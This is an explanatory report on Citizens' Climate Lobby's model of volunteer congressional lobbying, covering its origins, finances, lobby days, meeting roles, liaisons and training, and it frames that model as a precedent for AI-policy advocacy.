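# Citizens' Climate Lobby's volunteer lobbying model as a precedent for AI advocacy

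## What Citizens' Climate Lobby is and where its method came from

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) is an American non-profit that trains volunteers to lobby Congress on climate policy. Marshall Saunders, a former real estate broker from Coronado, California, founded it in 2007. Volunteers belong to local chapters and meet with their own members of Congress from both parties, or more often with those members' staff. For most of CCL's history, they mainly asked for a carbon fee and dividend, a charge on fossil fuels with the revenue paid out to households. Groups that want Congress to regulate artificial intelligence now also send volunteers to congressional offices, and CCL's record of nearly two decades is a precedent for judging what such lobbying can do.

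### How a congressional office works

The House of Representatives has 435 voting members, each elected by one district for two years. The Senate has 100, two from each state, elected for six years. Legislators have most reason to listen to their constituents, the people who live in their district or state, because constituents decide whether they keep their seats.

A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staffers and a few part-time or temporary ones. Senators have larger staffs, which grow with the state's population. The Washington office handles policy. A chief of staff runs it, a legislative director oversees the work on bills, and a handful of legislative assistants divide up the subjects, so the person who covers energy may also cover farming and transport. That assistant usually meets with visitors and reports to the legislator afterwards. The district office mostly helps constituents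 who have trouble with a federal agency, such as a late benefit payment. Volunteer lobbyists therefore spend most of their time with staffers. RESULTS, the anti-poverty group on which Saunders modelled CCL, counts more than 168,500 meetings and phone conversations with congressional staff since 1980, about 25 times its count of more than 6,600 face-to-face meetings with members of Congress.

Volunteers often ask a legislator to cosponsor a bill, which means formally signing on to a bill that another legislator has introduced. Signing on is easy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to schedule a hearing or a vote. Once a member introduces a bill, the chamber's leadership refers it to one or more committees, and the committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a committee vote. Most bills get no further. If the committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders still choose whether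 and when the full chamber takes it up, and in the Senate most bills then need 60 votes to end debate. House members can get around a reluctant chair with 218 signatures on a petition to force a bill out of committee, or with 290 cosponsors for a place on a special calendar, but few contested bills reach either number. Unpassed bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the sponsor has to start collecting names again. CCL's carbon bill had 75 sponsors and cosponsors in the House at the end of 2019 and never came to a vote.

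Joining a caucus commits a legislator to even less. A caucus is a voluntary group of members formed around a subject, and it cannot pass bills or send them to the floor. A legislator can join to show interest in the subject and meet colleagues who share it without taking a position on any particular law.

### From RESULTS to CCL

RESULTS began in 1980, when Sam Daley-Harris and other citizens set out to persuade Congress to act on global malnutrition. Its paid staff follow legislation and train the volunteers, who do the lobbying. RESULTS lists chapters in over 100 places in the United States. The volunteers also tried to influence newspapers from the start. In 1987, according to the Aspen Institute, they brought editorial writers from 28 American papers onto conference calls with Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi founder of a bank that makes small loans to the poor, who won the Nobel Peace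 Prize in 2006.

Saunders attended his first lobby meeting as a RESULTS volunteer in 1994. He later said he was terrified and struggled to remember what he was supposed to say. In 2006 he saw the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and began giving talks about how individuals could use less carbon. He came to think this advice was far too small for the problem. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby, Congress extended a law that gave $18 billion in subsidies to oil and coal companies while he was giving the talks.

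The founding story centers on a talk Saunders gave at a home for the elderly. Daley-Harris writes in *Trapped by Two Elderly Ladies in a Rest Home* that the first questioner found it hard to read by the new energy-saving bulbs and asked if she could use two in place of one old bulb. Saunders did not know what to answer. Then another woman asked what they should do, and he replied that thousands of ordinary people should lobby their members of Congress with one message, "in a relentless, unstoppable, yet friendly and respectful way". In Citizens' Climate Lobby's version, she asked him why he didn't do that. He put his own money into the group and launched it in October 2007, on the 6th by one CCL account and on the 20th by another. Daley-Harris had been coaching him for three months by the launch.

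Saunders's obituary on CCL's website describes CCL as based on the RESULTS methodology. *Citizens' Climate Lobby founder dies* (Sobczyk, 2019), an outside news report, gives the same origin and quotes Daley-Harris of RESULTS, who said that Saunders "took what I taught him to an entirely new level".

CCL's routines closely match those of RESULTS. Both organisations divide volunteers into local groups assigned to particular legislators, so each group has a fixed set of offices to lobby and every visitor is a constituent. Both hold a monthly national call. RESULTS volunteers in Texas say that on their call, all the groups hear a guest speaker (an expert, a journalist, a member of Congress or a staffer), get updates on current bills, rehearse a short prepared statement called a "laser talk", and commit to actions for the month. CCL's chapters likewise join a monthly call with a climate expert,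 practise lobbying and dealing with the press, and plan what to do next. The rehearsal matters because most volunteers start out as frightened as Saunders was. Both organisations also hold weekly calls for local group leaders and a yearly conference in Washington that ends with meetings on Capitol Hill.

The other main practice CCL inherited is writing letters to the editor and opinion articles. Congressional offices watch the local press for mentions of their member, so a letter that names the member is likely to reach the office even if few other people read it. According to the Aspen Institute, CCL's volunteers in the United States and Canada published more than 1,500 letters and opinion articles in 2013.

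The emphasis on courtesy also came from Saunders's reading of Gandhi. He told Rotary, the service club he had belonged to, that force does not work in the long run. Rotary's *Friendly persuasion* quotes him as saying, "As soon as you defeat somebody, you've made an enemy." Courtesy had a practical use for a climate group, since many other advocates had given up on Republicans.

### Why a fee and dividend

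CCL chose the carbon fee and dividend because it meant to visit both parties and needed a proposal that both might support. The government charges for fossil fuels at the mine, well or port of entry, raises the charge every year, and returns the money to households. Higher-emitting fuels become more expensive, and companies and families decide for themselves how to use less. CCL could offer Democrats falling emissions and a payment that protects people on low incomes, who tend to burn less fuel than the rich and so stand to get back more than they pay. It could offer Republicans a market price in place of new regulation, and a government that grows no larger because it keeps none of the revenue. George Shultz, who was secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, joined CCL's advisory board. In June 2014 volunteers brought both parties' offices a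 study by Regional Economic Models, Inc., a modelling firm, which projected 2.8 million additional jobs over twenty years. CCL had commissioned the study, which gave sceptical staffers a reason to discount it. The plan was also politically vulnerable because a charge that raises the price of petrol is easy to call a tax, even if the money is returned to households.

### Chapters, staff and money

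Volunteers run the chapters. Often one or two people start a chapter and recruit until there are enough members to open it formally. A group leader heads each chapter, and volunteer state coordinators are above the group leaders. A volunteer liaison maintains the relationship with one member of Congress on behalf of all the chapters in that member's district or state. Paid network directors recruit and train the state coordinators, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *State Coordinators*. The paid staff is small, with 24 people named in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Team* in the second half of 2025, three of them in government affairs.

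Two legal bodies share this staff. CCL is organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so it may lobby without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Citizens' Climate Education (CCE) is a 501(c)(3), which makes gifts to it deductible. In exchange, the law limits how much CCE may lobby, so it concentrates on training and public education. Most of the money goes through CCE, according to the audited accounts for 2025 (Citizens' Climate Education, *Financial Statements*, and Citizens' Climate Lobby, *Financial Statements*, both issued in June 2026).

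| | CCE 2024 | CCE 2025 | CCL 2024 | CCL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.99m | $4.88m | $0.96m | $0.85m |
| Spending | $4.61m | $3.50m | $1.00m | $0.71m |
| of which personnel | $3.20m | $2.46m | $0.64m | $0.45m |

CCL and CCE together took in about $5.7 million in 2025, including a one-off credit of $300,014 under a pandemic relief law, and spent about $4.2 million. Personnel costs, a better guide to the size of the operation, fell by about a quarter across the two. CCE usually pays the bills first and CCL reimburses it. These reimbursements came to $674,586 in 2025, nearly as much as CCL's total spending for the year. CCE also spent $274,750 that donors had set aside for outreach to conservatives.

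CCL's revenue was $257,000 in 2016, $2.4 million in 2021 and $723,000 in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Citizens Climate Lobby*, a compilation of its tax filings. In 2022 it spent almost $2 million, twice what it raised. Individual donors supplied 90 per cent of the funding in 2023 and 2024, and foundations and conference fees supplied the rest, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Financials and Annual Report*. The group refuses money from fossil fuel companies.

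### Growth, and how many chapters there are

Three people went to Washington for Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) in 2009. *Report from the Field* (2013) records that 25 followed in 2010 and visited 54 offices, 82 volunteers reached more than 140 offices in 2011, and attendance rose to 180 in 2012 and 370 in 2013. In June 2014, more than 600 volunteers held 507 meetings, according to the CCL article *Making the Great Climate March Last More Than Just One Day* (Inside Climate News). Congress has 535 voting members, so a single lobby day could hardly produce many more. Recent lobby days have had somewhat fewer meetings. More than 800 volunteers held more than 400 meetings in July 2025, according to CCL's *Weekly Briefing* (2025), and CCL's count for 2026 is more than 750 volunteers and again more than 400 meetings. CCL has added meetings at other times of year, including a week of video calls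 in November 2025 for which it announced more than 300 volunteer teams.

Sign-ups grew fastest after Donald Trump's first election. According to figures CCL gave Green Energy Times for *Climate Activity That Makes a Difference* (2017), it averaged 395 new supporters a week before November 2016, and the rate then rose to nearly two and a half times that level. When Saunders died in December 2019, CCL claimed between 180,000 and 200,000 supporters worldwide. Supporters are people who have registered, and only a small fraction ever attend a meeting in a congressional office.

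The number of chapters is harder to pin down, because figures from different years and for different territories circulate side by side.

| Chapters | Date | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | September 2014 | Includes Canada | Inside Climate News |
| More than 550, of which 460 in the US | December 2019 | Worldwide | Citizens' Climate Lobby |
| 561 | December 2019 | Worldwide | Sobczyk |
| 360 "active" | 2025 | Not stated | CaPA |
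| About 350 | April 2026 | United States | KPCW |
| "500+" | Undated, online in 2026 | Not stated | Citizens' Climate Lobby |

The 2025 entry comes from a directory of advocacy groups kept by CaPA (Clean and Prosperous America), in which the groups report most of their own data. The April 2026 entry comes from *Citizens' Climate Lobby to host two April events*, a story by the Utah radio station KPCW. An undated figure of 568 active chapters also circulates. It is so close to the 2019 worldwide totals that it is almost certainly a worldwide count too, and the "500+" in the description of CCL's home page probably is as well.

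Only the American chapters matter for lobbying Congress, and the best current figure is about 350. CCL had 460 in 2019, which suggests it has lost roughly a quarter of its American chapters in six years. Part of the drop may come from removing dormant chapters from its list, but the cut in personnel and the smaller number of lobby-day meetings also suggest that the organization has shrunk.

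## How a lobby day works

Preparation for the 2026 summer lobby day of Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) began months ahead. According to the programme in CCL's *The CCL Summer Conference & Lobby Day*, volunteers gathered for the conference at a Washington hotel on Sunday 26 July, trained there on Monday, and met congressional offices between 9 am and 6 pm on the lobby day, Tuesday 28 July.

### Booking the meetings and making up the teams

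By mid-April, Citizens' Climate Lobby had announced in its weekly bulletin that registration was open. Volunteers who register do not book their own meetings. Before the spring 2026 lobby day, the organization said that liaisons and paid staff would make the appointments and asked everyone else not to. This spares offices from getting several requests from the same group. For the summer day, volunteers could also apply to be appointment setters. Appointment setters recorded their bookings in an online form, the *Appointment Setting Log*, which had a target date of 20 July, eight days before the meetings.

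Many bookings come in late. Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) said its liaisons had booked 120 meetings for the autumn 2025 round by 5 November, and it announced more than 300 twelve days later. Offices also move or cancel meetings at short notice and sometimes limit the number of visitors. Booking meetings would probably be the hardest part of the day for a new group to copy, since its volunteers would be asking for time from offices that had never heard of them.

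CCL then sorts the volunteers into teams. For the spring day, it expected teams of five or six, with each volunteer attending two or three meetings. The July totals of 750 people and 400 meetings fit this pattern, since teams of five would average between two and three meetings per person.

CCL required at least one constituent in every spring meeting and filled the other places with volunteers from elsewhere, because its members are spread unevenly across the country. About 40 people from New Jersey planned to lobby in July 2026 (Sparta Independent, *Sparta student to lobby Congress on clean energy, lower utility costs*, 2026). Vermont's delegation of nine included three people from elsewhere (Vermont Business Magazine, *Vermont climate advocates head to D.C*, 2026). A group of four from Montana met with the offices of both of the state's senators and both of its House members (Paone, *Advocating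 for Bipartisan Energy and Forest Solutions on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

One volunteer from a state is a constituent of both its senators, so the Senate is easy to cover. The House is harder, because 750 volunteers would average fewer than two for each of its 435 districts even if spread evenly. Some House offices probably met a team with only one local resident, and CCL has little to offer an office when nobody travels from its district.

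### Training

First-time lobbyists must take a course called Climate Advocate Training, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby Meeting Toolkit*. They can take it online or at the conference. The toolkit, a web page, also has briefing sheets, descriptions of team roles, forms for the minutes and printable thank-you cards. In July 2026 there were also two online briefings, on the 16th and the 21st. Citizens' Climate Lobby New Mexico added its own practice session on the 25th, open to people who had never lobbied and those not going to Washington.

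The Monday of the conference began with speeches, then a half-hour briefing from CCL's government affairs staff on the requests and the state of negotiations in Congress. An hour-long session then covered BRIDGE (Building Relationships in Dialogue, Growth, and Engagement), CCL's method for talking with people who disagree. Its premise is that facts alone rarely change minds, so volunteers practise asking questions and listening for what the other person values. Another half-hour covered how to discuss permitting reform with offices ranging from progressive Democrats to conservative Republicans. In the afternoon, newcomers could spend 75 minutes learning how a meeting runs and rehearsing. Teams had the evening from 5:30 pm to plan.

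Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Preparing For CCL Summer Conference and Lobby Day* describes three days of sessions before the June 2024 lobby day. In 2026 there was one full day, and people at home could watch the main sessions for $20.

Each team also fills in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Meeting Plan Template* for each office, listing whom it will meet, which of its members are constituents, what it will thank the legislator for and what it will request. CCL advises teams to choose the two or three most important topics, save the rest for later meetings, and leave time for whatever the staffer wants to raise. The team writes open-ended questions for each topic, such as what solution to climate change the legislator prefers. CCL describes the template as advisory, and a team can drop the plan if the conversation goes somewhere more useful.

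### Roles within a team

Every volunteer has a job, and in a small team one person may have several. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby Team Role Descriptions* sets them out:

- The leader assigns the roles beforehand, keeps the meeting to its plan and brings quieter people in. If the liaison for that office is absent, the leader briefs the liaison afterwards.
- The appreciator thanks the legislator for something specific.
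- The time monitor asks at the start how long the office has and warns the team when five minutes remain.
- The asker presents the request and leaves a one-page summary of it behind.
- The notetaker writes down what the legislator or staffer says.
- The deliverer brings letters from constituents or endorsements from community leaders.
- The follow-up volunteer sends further material and a thank-you card.
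- The photographer takes a picture, with permission, for social media.

Where possible, CCL gives the jobs of appreciator and asker to constituents. The appreciation can be for something unrelated to climate, which makes it easier to find something sincere to say to an opponent of climate policy. Squire's *Practice effective climate lobbying with a meeting demonstration* gives the example of a veteran who thanks a legislator for supporting a bill that helps veterans in the district.

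CCL's guides differ on how much volunteers should talk. In the role descriptions, the time monitor tries to split talking time evenly between the team and the office. Zakrzewski, in *How to meet with your member of Congress*, prefers that the legislator or staffer do most of the talking and wants the notetaker to ignore what the volunteers say. Even with an equal split, five volunteers have about three minutes each in a half-hour meeting. The team also counts the open questions it asks and records the number in its minutes, which gives CCL a rough check on whether its volunteers are listening.

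### The requests

In July 2026 the primary ask was permitting reform, which Nuccitelli's *Prepping for our primary ask* explained to volunteers beforehand. CCL wanted both parties to finish negotiating a package that would speed approval of power lines and other energy projects. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Call Congress Day*, volunteers also asked offices to support the Fix Our Forests Act, a bill meant to reduce wildfires, and to fully fund the Forest Service for 2027.

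CCL adjusts its requests and its arguments to the party of the office. According to its *Summer 2025 Lobby Training* (2025), volunteers asked both parties for permitting reform and for money for clean energy programmes, and they also asked Republicans to soften the phase-out of clean energy tax credits. The slides gave lower costs as a reason for permitting reform to both parties, adding energy independence and a more reliable grid for Republican offices, and rising demand for power and lower emissions for Democratic ones. As a second request, volunteers raised the forests bill with all senators and House Democrats, and could ask Republicans to look into a tariff on imports from countries with dirtier industry.

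CCL made the same permitting request to both parties but gave each different reasons. This can look like manipulation, but all of the reasons could be true at once. Asking two offices for conflicting things would be a real problem, and the written sheets make that risky because an office can pass its copy to a colleague in the other party. Separate sheets are not new, as CCL's *Primary Ask (Leave Behind)* lists one on permitting reform for each party in autumn 2024.

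### A sample half-hour meeting

The meeting below is an invented example. It follows the order in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby Meeting Outline (Initial Meeting)*, but uses the July 2026 requests in place of the carbon fee bill in its sample wording. The sequence and the five-minute warning come from the outline, and the other timings are estimates. Five volunteers, three of them constituents, are meeting a senator's energy staffer for the first time.

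| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The leader thanks the staffer for seeing them. The time monitor asks how long she has, and she offers half an hour. |
| 1–5 | Each volunteer gives a name, a home town and a reason for working on climate change. The staffer introduces herself. |
| 5–6 | The appreciator thanks the senator for backing a bill that helps veterans in the state. |
| 6–7 | The leader states CCL's purpose, and the deliverer hands over letters from constituents. |
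| 7–8 | The asker requests the senator's support for a bipartisan permitting package and says the team will return to it after hearing the staffer's view. |
| 8–13 | A volunteer asks what might keep the senator from supporting such a package. The staffer says he worries that power companies will take farmland for new lines. Another volunteer repeats the concern back to check that the team has understood it. |
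| 13–20 | A volunteer asks whether she would like to hear how the proposals treat landowners, and explains only after she agrees. She raises further questions. |
| 20–25 | The leader asks whose opinion in the state matters to the senator on this subject. The staffer names a farmers' association. The time monitor signals that five minutes remain. |
| 25–27 | The asker hands over the one-page sheet and asks whether the senator is willing to support the package now. The staffer cannot commit him. |
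| 27–28 | The asker checks what is holding him back, then asks for something smaller, a vote for the Fix Our Forests Act. |
| 28–30 | The follow-up volunteer asks what further material she wants, in what form, and when to get in touch. The team thanks her and takes a photograph if she agrees. |

On this plan, thanks and introductions take seven minutes, conversation seventeen, the primary ask three, the second ask one and the close two. Squire quotes a CCL trainer who warned that the "worst outcome is you leave and they have no idea why they are there". Volunteers make the primary ask early to prevent this and repeat it at the end to get an answer.

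The office often says no to the team's request. The team should then find out why, because the reason becomes the subject of the next meeting. In Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby Meeting Outline (After Initial Meeting)*, the volunteers open by summarising what the office told them last time and then bring a response to it. In one of CCL's examples, a staffer had worried about how higher energy prices would affect the people least able to afford them, and the team returned with a study of different income groups in that district.

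A supporting ask is a smaller request for an office that has declined the primary ask. CCL describes it in the outlines as a step towards the primary ask, which made sense when CCL was working mainly for one carbon bill. By 2026 the supporting ask was a separate bill on forests, and an office that agreed to it moved no closer to supporting permitting reform, the primary ask. It still gave volunteers a request the office could accept and a reason to come back.

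### After the meeting

After leaving the office, the team compares impressions in a quiet spot in the corridor. Squire recommends that they check the notes together, confirm who will follow up, and sign a thank-you card for someone to take back to the office. The team should contact the office again within a day or two. The notetaker types the notes into an online form the same day, while people still remember who said what.

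Supporters at home reinforce the meetings with phone calls. In 2026 CCL scheduled these for 27 July, the day before the meetings, so that offices would know visitors were coming. The suggested script has callers name their town, say that people from their community will visit the next day, and ask the office to listen to them. Most callers reach voicemail, which a staffer checks later. CCL's goal was 2,500 calls, compared with the 2,019 it says supporters made over two days the year before. Spread over 535 voting members, 2,500 calls is fewer than five per office, so the calls would not put much pressure on an office by themselves.

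### Lobbying in autumn and spring

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) now describes its summer conference as in person and its November or December one as virtual. It used to hold an in-person autumn event, and Squire's article prepared volunteers for two November days in Washington. The autumn lobby week was virtual by 2024, according to CCL's *Reviewing Primary and Secondary Asks* (2024).

Citizens' Climate Lobby held an online conference on 14 and 15 November 2025, which more than 870 volunteers and chapters joined, followed by a week of video meetings with congressional offices from the 17th to the 21st (Citizens' Climate Lobby, *Grassroots climate advocates hold 300+ virtual lobby meetings with congressional offices*, 2025). A government shutdown pushed some of the meetings towards December (Tennant, *Steady progress toward big wins*, 2025). Volunteers asked every office for permitting reform,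 senators and House Democrats to support the forests bill, and House Republicans to back a fee on carbon-intensive imports. Supporters had made 812 calls towards a target of 1,000 by the time Tennant wrote.

Video meetings help a group that depends on constituents. Someone who can't afford a trip to Washington, or can't take three days off work, can still spend half an hour talking to their representative's office.

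Since 2020, CCL has also run a separate spring lobby day for conservative volunteers, who meet only Republican offices. CCL asks applicants a few questions to check that they are right of centre. The 2025 event was on Capitol Hill in March, according to CCL. The 2026 event was virtual, with a conference on 18 April and meetings from 21 April. *CCL's 2026 Conservative Conference and Lobby Day puts permitting front and center* (Winchester, 2026) reports that 70 people attended the conference and that volunteers held 45 meetings, when CCL had aimed for about 30 offices.

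The case for a separate conservative lobby day is that Republican staffers may listen more openly to fellow conservatives, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House in 2026. Winchester quotes Jennifer Tyler, CCL's head of government affairs, arguing that Republicans would pass bills whether or not climate groups tried to improve them. The drawback is that seventy volunteers cannot include a constituent from most Republican districts, and CCL told participants in advance that teams would mix constituents with people from elsewhere.

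### What the attendance figures measure

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) published its July 2026 count in *750+ grassroots volunteers visit Capitol Hill in support of climate action* (2026). The table lists it with counts from earlier years and from the virtual rounds.

| Lobby round | Format | Volunteers | Meetings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2012 | In person | 180 | Not given | *Report from the Field* |
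| Summer 2013 | In person | 370 | Not given | *Report from the Field* |
| June 2014 | In person | More than 600 | 507 | Inside Climate News |
| July 2025 | In person | More than 800 | More than 400 | Citizens' Climate Lobby |
| November 2025 | Video | More than 300 teams | More than 300 announced | Citizens' Climate Lobby |
| April 2026 | Video, conservatives only | 70 at the conference | 45 | Winchester |
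| July 2026 | In person | More than 750 | More than 400 | Citizens' Climate Lobby |

Local papers gave a higher number for July 2026 than the 750 in CCL's release. Vermont Business Magazine reported nearly 900 volunteers, but it published five days before the lobby day and was describing the number CCL expected. Paone's letter in the *Flathead Beacon*, a Montana paper, gave the same figure after the event, but Paone may have taken it from the advance publicity. CCL's release is the better source because CCL issued it after the event and had little reason to understate turnout.

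The July 2026 lobby day drew about a quarter more volunteers than the one in June 2014, but probably had about a fifth fewer meetings. It seems that teams were larger or that each volunteer attended fewer meetings. Beyond a few hundred volunteers, the number of offices that agree to meet and the number of districts with a constituent in Washington that day limit how many meetings take place.

The meeting count is the number of times CCL got a team into an office or onto a video call. A meeting with a junior staffer counts the same as one with a senator, and the great majority are likely to be with staff, as they are for RESULTS. The asker poses a direct question near the end of each meeting and the notetaker files the reply, so CCL could work out how many offices agreed to the primary ask, but its July 2026 release gives only the number of meetings.

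## Volunteer liaisons and the rules of the relationship

Between lobby days, liaisons keep up CCL's contact with congressional offices. CCL wants a liaison for each of the 541 members of Congress, including the non-voting members who represent territories such as Guam. It has more than 700 liaisons, according to CCL's *Becoming A CCL Liaison*. That total probably includes the backup liaisons that many offices have, so some offices may still have no liaison.

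### Choosing and training a liaison

Anyone who wants to be a liaison first takes Climate Advocate Training and then asks the local group leader or the state coordinator whether the district needs one. They go through the job description together, and if both think the match is good, the leader or coordinator sends the volunteer's name to the staff who run the programme. A chapter with a district to itself picks its own candidate after consulting the state coordinator or CCL's staff, while chapters that share a district choose together. A senator's liaison covers a whole state, so leaders from elsewhere in the state also have a say.

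CCL looks for liaisons who know its goals and culture, get on well with others and can commit for a long time. The formal training is short. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Getting Started As A Liaison* lists three online courses, on the role, on researching a member of Congress and on booking meetings. The January 2026 session on the role lasted 37 minutes. After the training, liaisons can join video calls with CCL's staff on the second and fourth Mondays of each month and use an online group that other volunteers cannot see.

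### The work between lobby days

A new liaison starts by researching the legislator's committees, voting record, donors, personal interests and most trusted local supporters. The liaison also requests meetings, both in Washington and locally, and draws up the agenda. Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) doubts that one person can do everything and encourages liaisons to share the work with their chapter. The backup liaison often deals with the district office while the primary liaison deals with the legislative staff in Washington. CCL volunteers called delegates have a parallel role, keeping in touch with influential people outside Congress.

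CCL asks liaisons to send congressional offices short, timely emails every so often, and it values usefulness over volume. CCL's *Getting To Know Your Member of Congress* advises volunteers to send studies of local climate impacts or household costs only if the office asks, because long or irrelevant emails can lower the group's standing.

Some liaisons help a legislator hold a public event. Winnie Lindstam, liaison to Dean Phillips, then a Democratic representative from Minnesota, arranged for volunteers to talk with his office about a community conversation on climate. Phillips hosted it for 24 people, split between conservatives and liberals, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby. Steady contact can also help volunteers get a chance to speak. In Citizens' Climate Lobby's *CCLers highlight climate at town halls*, the Michigan volunteer Annis Pratt says that Haley Stevens, another House Democrat,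 knew her well after years of contact and insisted that the moderator call on her.

After each meeting, the liaison makes sure the minutes reach the Action Tracker, CCL's online log. CCL tells volunteers to consult the record of past meetings when they research a member of Congress, so a new liaison does not have to start from nothing. Liaisons keep the contents private. CCL does not publish liaisons' contact details, partly because strangers who ask for them often want confidential information about an office, and partly because volunteers from other districts sometimes press a liaison to take actions that are awkward to refuse. As a result, liaisons cannot easily compare notes across districts, although some state coordinators hold monthly calls for the liaisons in their state.

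### When a legislator leaves

Liaisons keep working with a retiring legislator, who can still vote until the end of the year, while chapters prepare for the successor. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Campaign Season Activities* advises volunteers to follow all the candidates, note their personal stories and main backers, and get to know local people whom the eventual winner might trust. Chapters may not endorse anyone, and if they invite one candidate to speak they must invite them all. Volunteers can campaign as private individuals, but CCL asks its best-known local leaders to consider whether people will distinguish their personal campaigning from their work for CCL.

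After a new member takes office, the first meetings are mostly introductions. New members may not have decided where they stand on climate, so volunteers introduce themselves as teachers, parents and business owners from the district and listen to the member before bringing up policy. CCL also recommends a fresh start with re-elected members, since their priorities may change when a new Congress begins.

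A liaison can stay with a seat when its occupant changes. Mark Fackler of CCL's chapter in Durango, Colorado, was the liaison to Lauren Boebert, a Republican who moved to another district in the 2024 election. According to *CCL's Fall Lobbying Asks*, he was to become liaison to her successor, Jeff Hurd, also a Republican, in January 2025. He already knew the district but would have to build trust with Hurd's staff from the beginning unless some of Boebert's staff stayed on.

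### The rules of conduct and CCL's reasons for them

CCL justifies its rules with a theory, taught in *CCL's Theory of Change*, that whether a legislator acts depends on three conditions. Climate policy must be "salient", meaning the member can see that people across the district expect action; "feasible", which CCL uses unusually to mean that the member personally thinks the policy is a good idea; and "safe", meaning the member believes that supporting it will not lose them votes or allies. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another, but CCL considers safety the rarest and most essential. In an autumn 2025 survey of its volunteers, only 42 per cent thought their own member felt politically safe to act on climate.

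Volunteers begin by thanking the member of Congress because CCL expects a member who feels respected to find it easier to see climate action as a positive step. CCL describes this as appreciation for public service, so volunteers should thank opponents and candidates as well as allies.

Volunteers listen before asking because CCL believes that pushing people to change makes them resist. CCL borrowed the idea from Charles Reich, a legal scholar who defined power as something that draws a genuine response from other people. CCL contrasts this with force, which it says includes shaming, correcting and debating. Volunteers do not always follow this advice strictly. When E&E News, which covers energy and the environment, followed a CCL lobby day during Scott Pruitt's time as head of the Environmental Protection Agency (2017–18), a volunteer from Houston said that staffers sometimes need a primer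 on climate change before a conversation about their district can start.

CCL seeks shared values with members, claiming that they commit more easily to a policy that fits what they already believe. E&E News described how Samantha Panchèvre, a student, discussed the merits of the term "climate denier" after visiting a House Democrat, then decided to soften her language for Republican Senate staffers. Her group told them about the harm to farmers and fishermen in their state. Another volunteer on her team recommended presenting the carbon fee to Republicans as insurance against risk.

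CCL also tells volunteers never to embarrass an office. They must not repeat what a member or staffer says in a meeting, even a question or a simple statement of support, because the speaker may not have meant it for the public. CCL warns that a single leak could end the relationship. Chapters may not attack candidates either, since a candidate may be the next member of Congress. The rule also covers fundraising, and E&E News noted that the group sent no appeals exploiting Pruitt's ethics scandals.

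Volunteers go back after a refusal because Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) wants all members of Congress to hear from constituents, whatever the members' position, and because it needs votes from both parties. Volunteers from Pittsburgh told E&E News that a climate law passed by Democrats alone would face the kind of attacks that Republicans made on the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. CCL's *Scheduling A Meeting With Congress* warns that a scheduler may turn down a request that looks like the last one, so a return visit needs a new purpose.

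### BRIDGE, the training in disagreement

CCL launched BRIDGE on 10 January 2026. Tennant describes a course of three units with three lessons each, released over the first three quarters of the year. More than 200 volunteers attended the first live session. CCL estimates that each unit takes one to two hours, so the whole course would take three to six hours.

According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *BRIDGE*, the opening unit teaches that people judge by intuition first and find reasons afterwards. It then introduces moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. In the version CCL uses, moral judgements draw on six concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), which conservatives and progressives weigh differently. Volunteers practise "moral reframing", arguing for the same policy from a value the listener holds. One of CCL's sample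 speakers, a veteran, supports clean energy because dependence on fossil fuels puts soldiers at risk. At the March 2026 session, volunteers spent nearly eight minutes on a role play with a county commissioner, according to CCL's *Applying Moral Reframing to Climate Policy* (2026).

The next unit applies this to Congress. Volunteers study the three conditions, research their own member, and place the member on a scale of support to find a realistic next step. The last unit covers conversation. It teaches motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change through open-ended questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summary. It also draws on the journalist Amanda Ripley's work on conflicts that have become matters of identity and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion.

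CCL says it has been in touch with nearly all the researchers whose work it uses. It is less clear whether the methods work on Congress. Moral reframing and motivational interviewing help individuals change their own minds, but a legislator's vote also depends on party leaders, donors and primary voters. A volunteer could do everything right with a sympathetic staffer and still lose the vote. To evaluate BRIDGE, CCL asked volunteers in April 2026 to describe a moment when it had improved a conversation, which will collect successes but cannot show how common they are.

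### Conservative volunteers and Republican offices

CCL tries to match volunteers with politicians who share their political leanings. It prefers that volunteers on the right attend Republican campaign events and volunteers on the left attend Democratic ones, and its conservative lobby day does the same for meetings. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *50 climate volunteers ➡️ 47 Republican offices*, volunteers at the March 2025 event mainly asked Republicans to protect clean energy tax credits. Offices that had offered ten minutes sometimes gave twenty or thirty. CCL's Jennifer Tyler said that the economy was the starting point with many Republican offices, and that lower pollution came up later as an extra benefit.

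At the 2026 event, conservative volunteers asked Republican offices for a deal on permitting reform. As a starting point, they offered a draft bill on power lines by Democratic senators John Hickenlooper and Alex Padilla, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Another successful Conservative Lobby Day* (2026). Progressive volunteers would probably have found it harder to offer Republicans a Democratic draft.

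CCL has long held that Republicans are more open on climate than their public image suggests. In 2015 Mark Reynolds, then its executive director, wrote in a Michigan newspaper that the popular picture of Republicans in denial was a myth, citing visits by 800 volunteers to more than 500 congressional offices. thinc.blog's *Can Republicans Climb Down on Climate Change?* (2015) quoted the article and called Reynolds optimistic, adding that no Republican had yet taken the lead on the issue. Outsiders cannot easily check claims like Reynolds's because CCL's volunteers keep private what each office tells them.

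### A former staffer's account

Tyler worked on Capitol Hill for seven years before she joined CCL, and she met its volunteers there as a staffer. In *Seeing both sides of lobbying*, she says that one June meeting with her boss, a House member she does not name, "went perfectly". The office already knew its local volunteers so well that they spent most of the meeting talking about local sports. The member cosponsored the bill in CCL's supporting ask, and the office "got further" on the primary ask.

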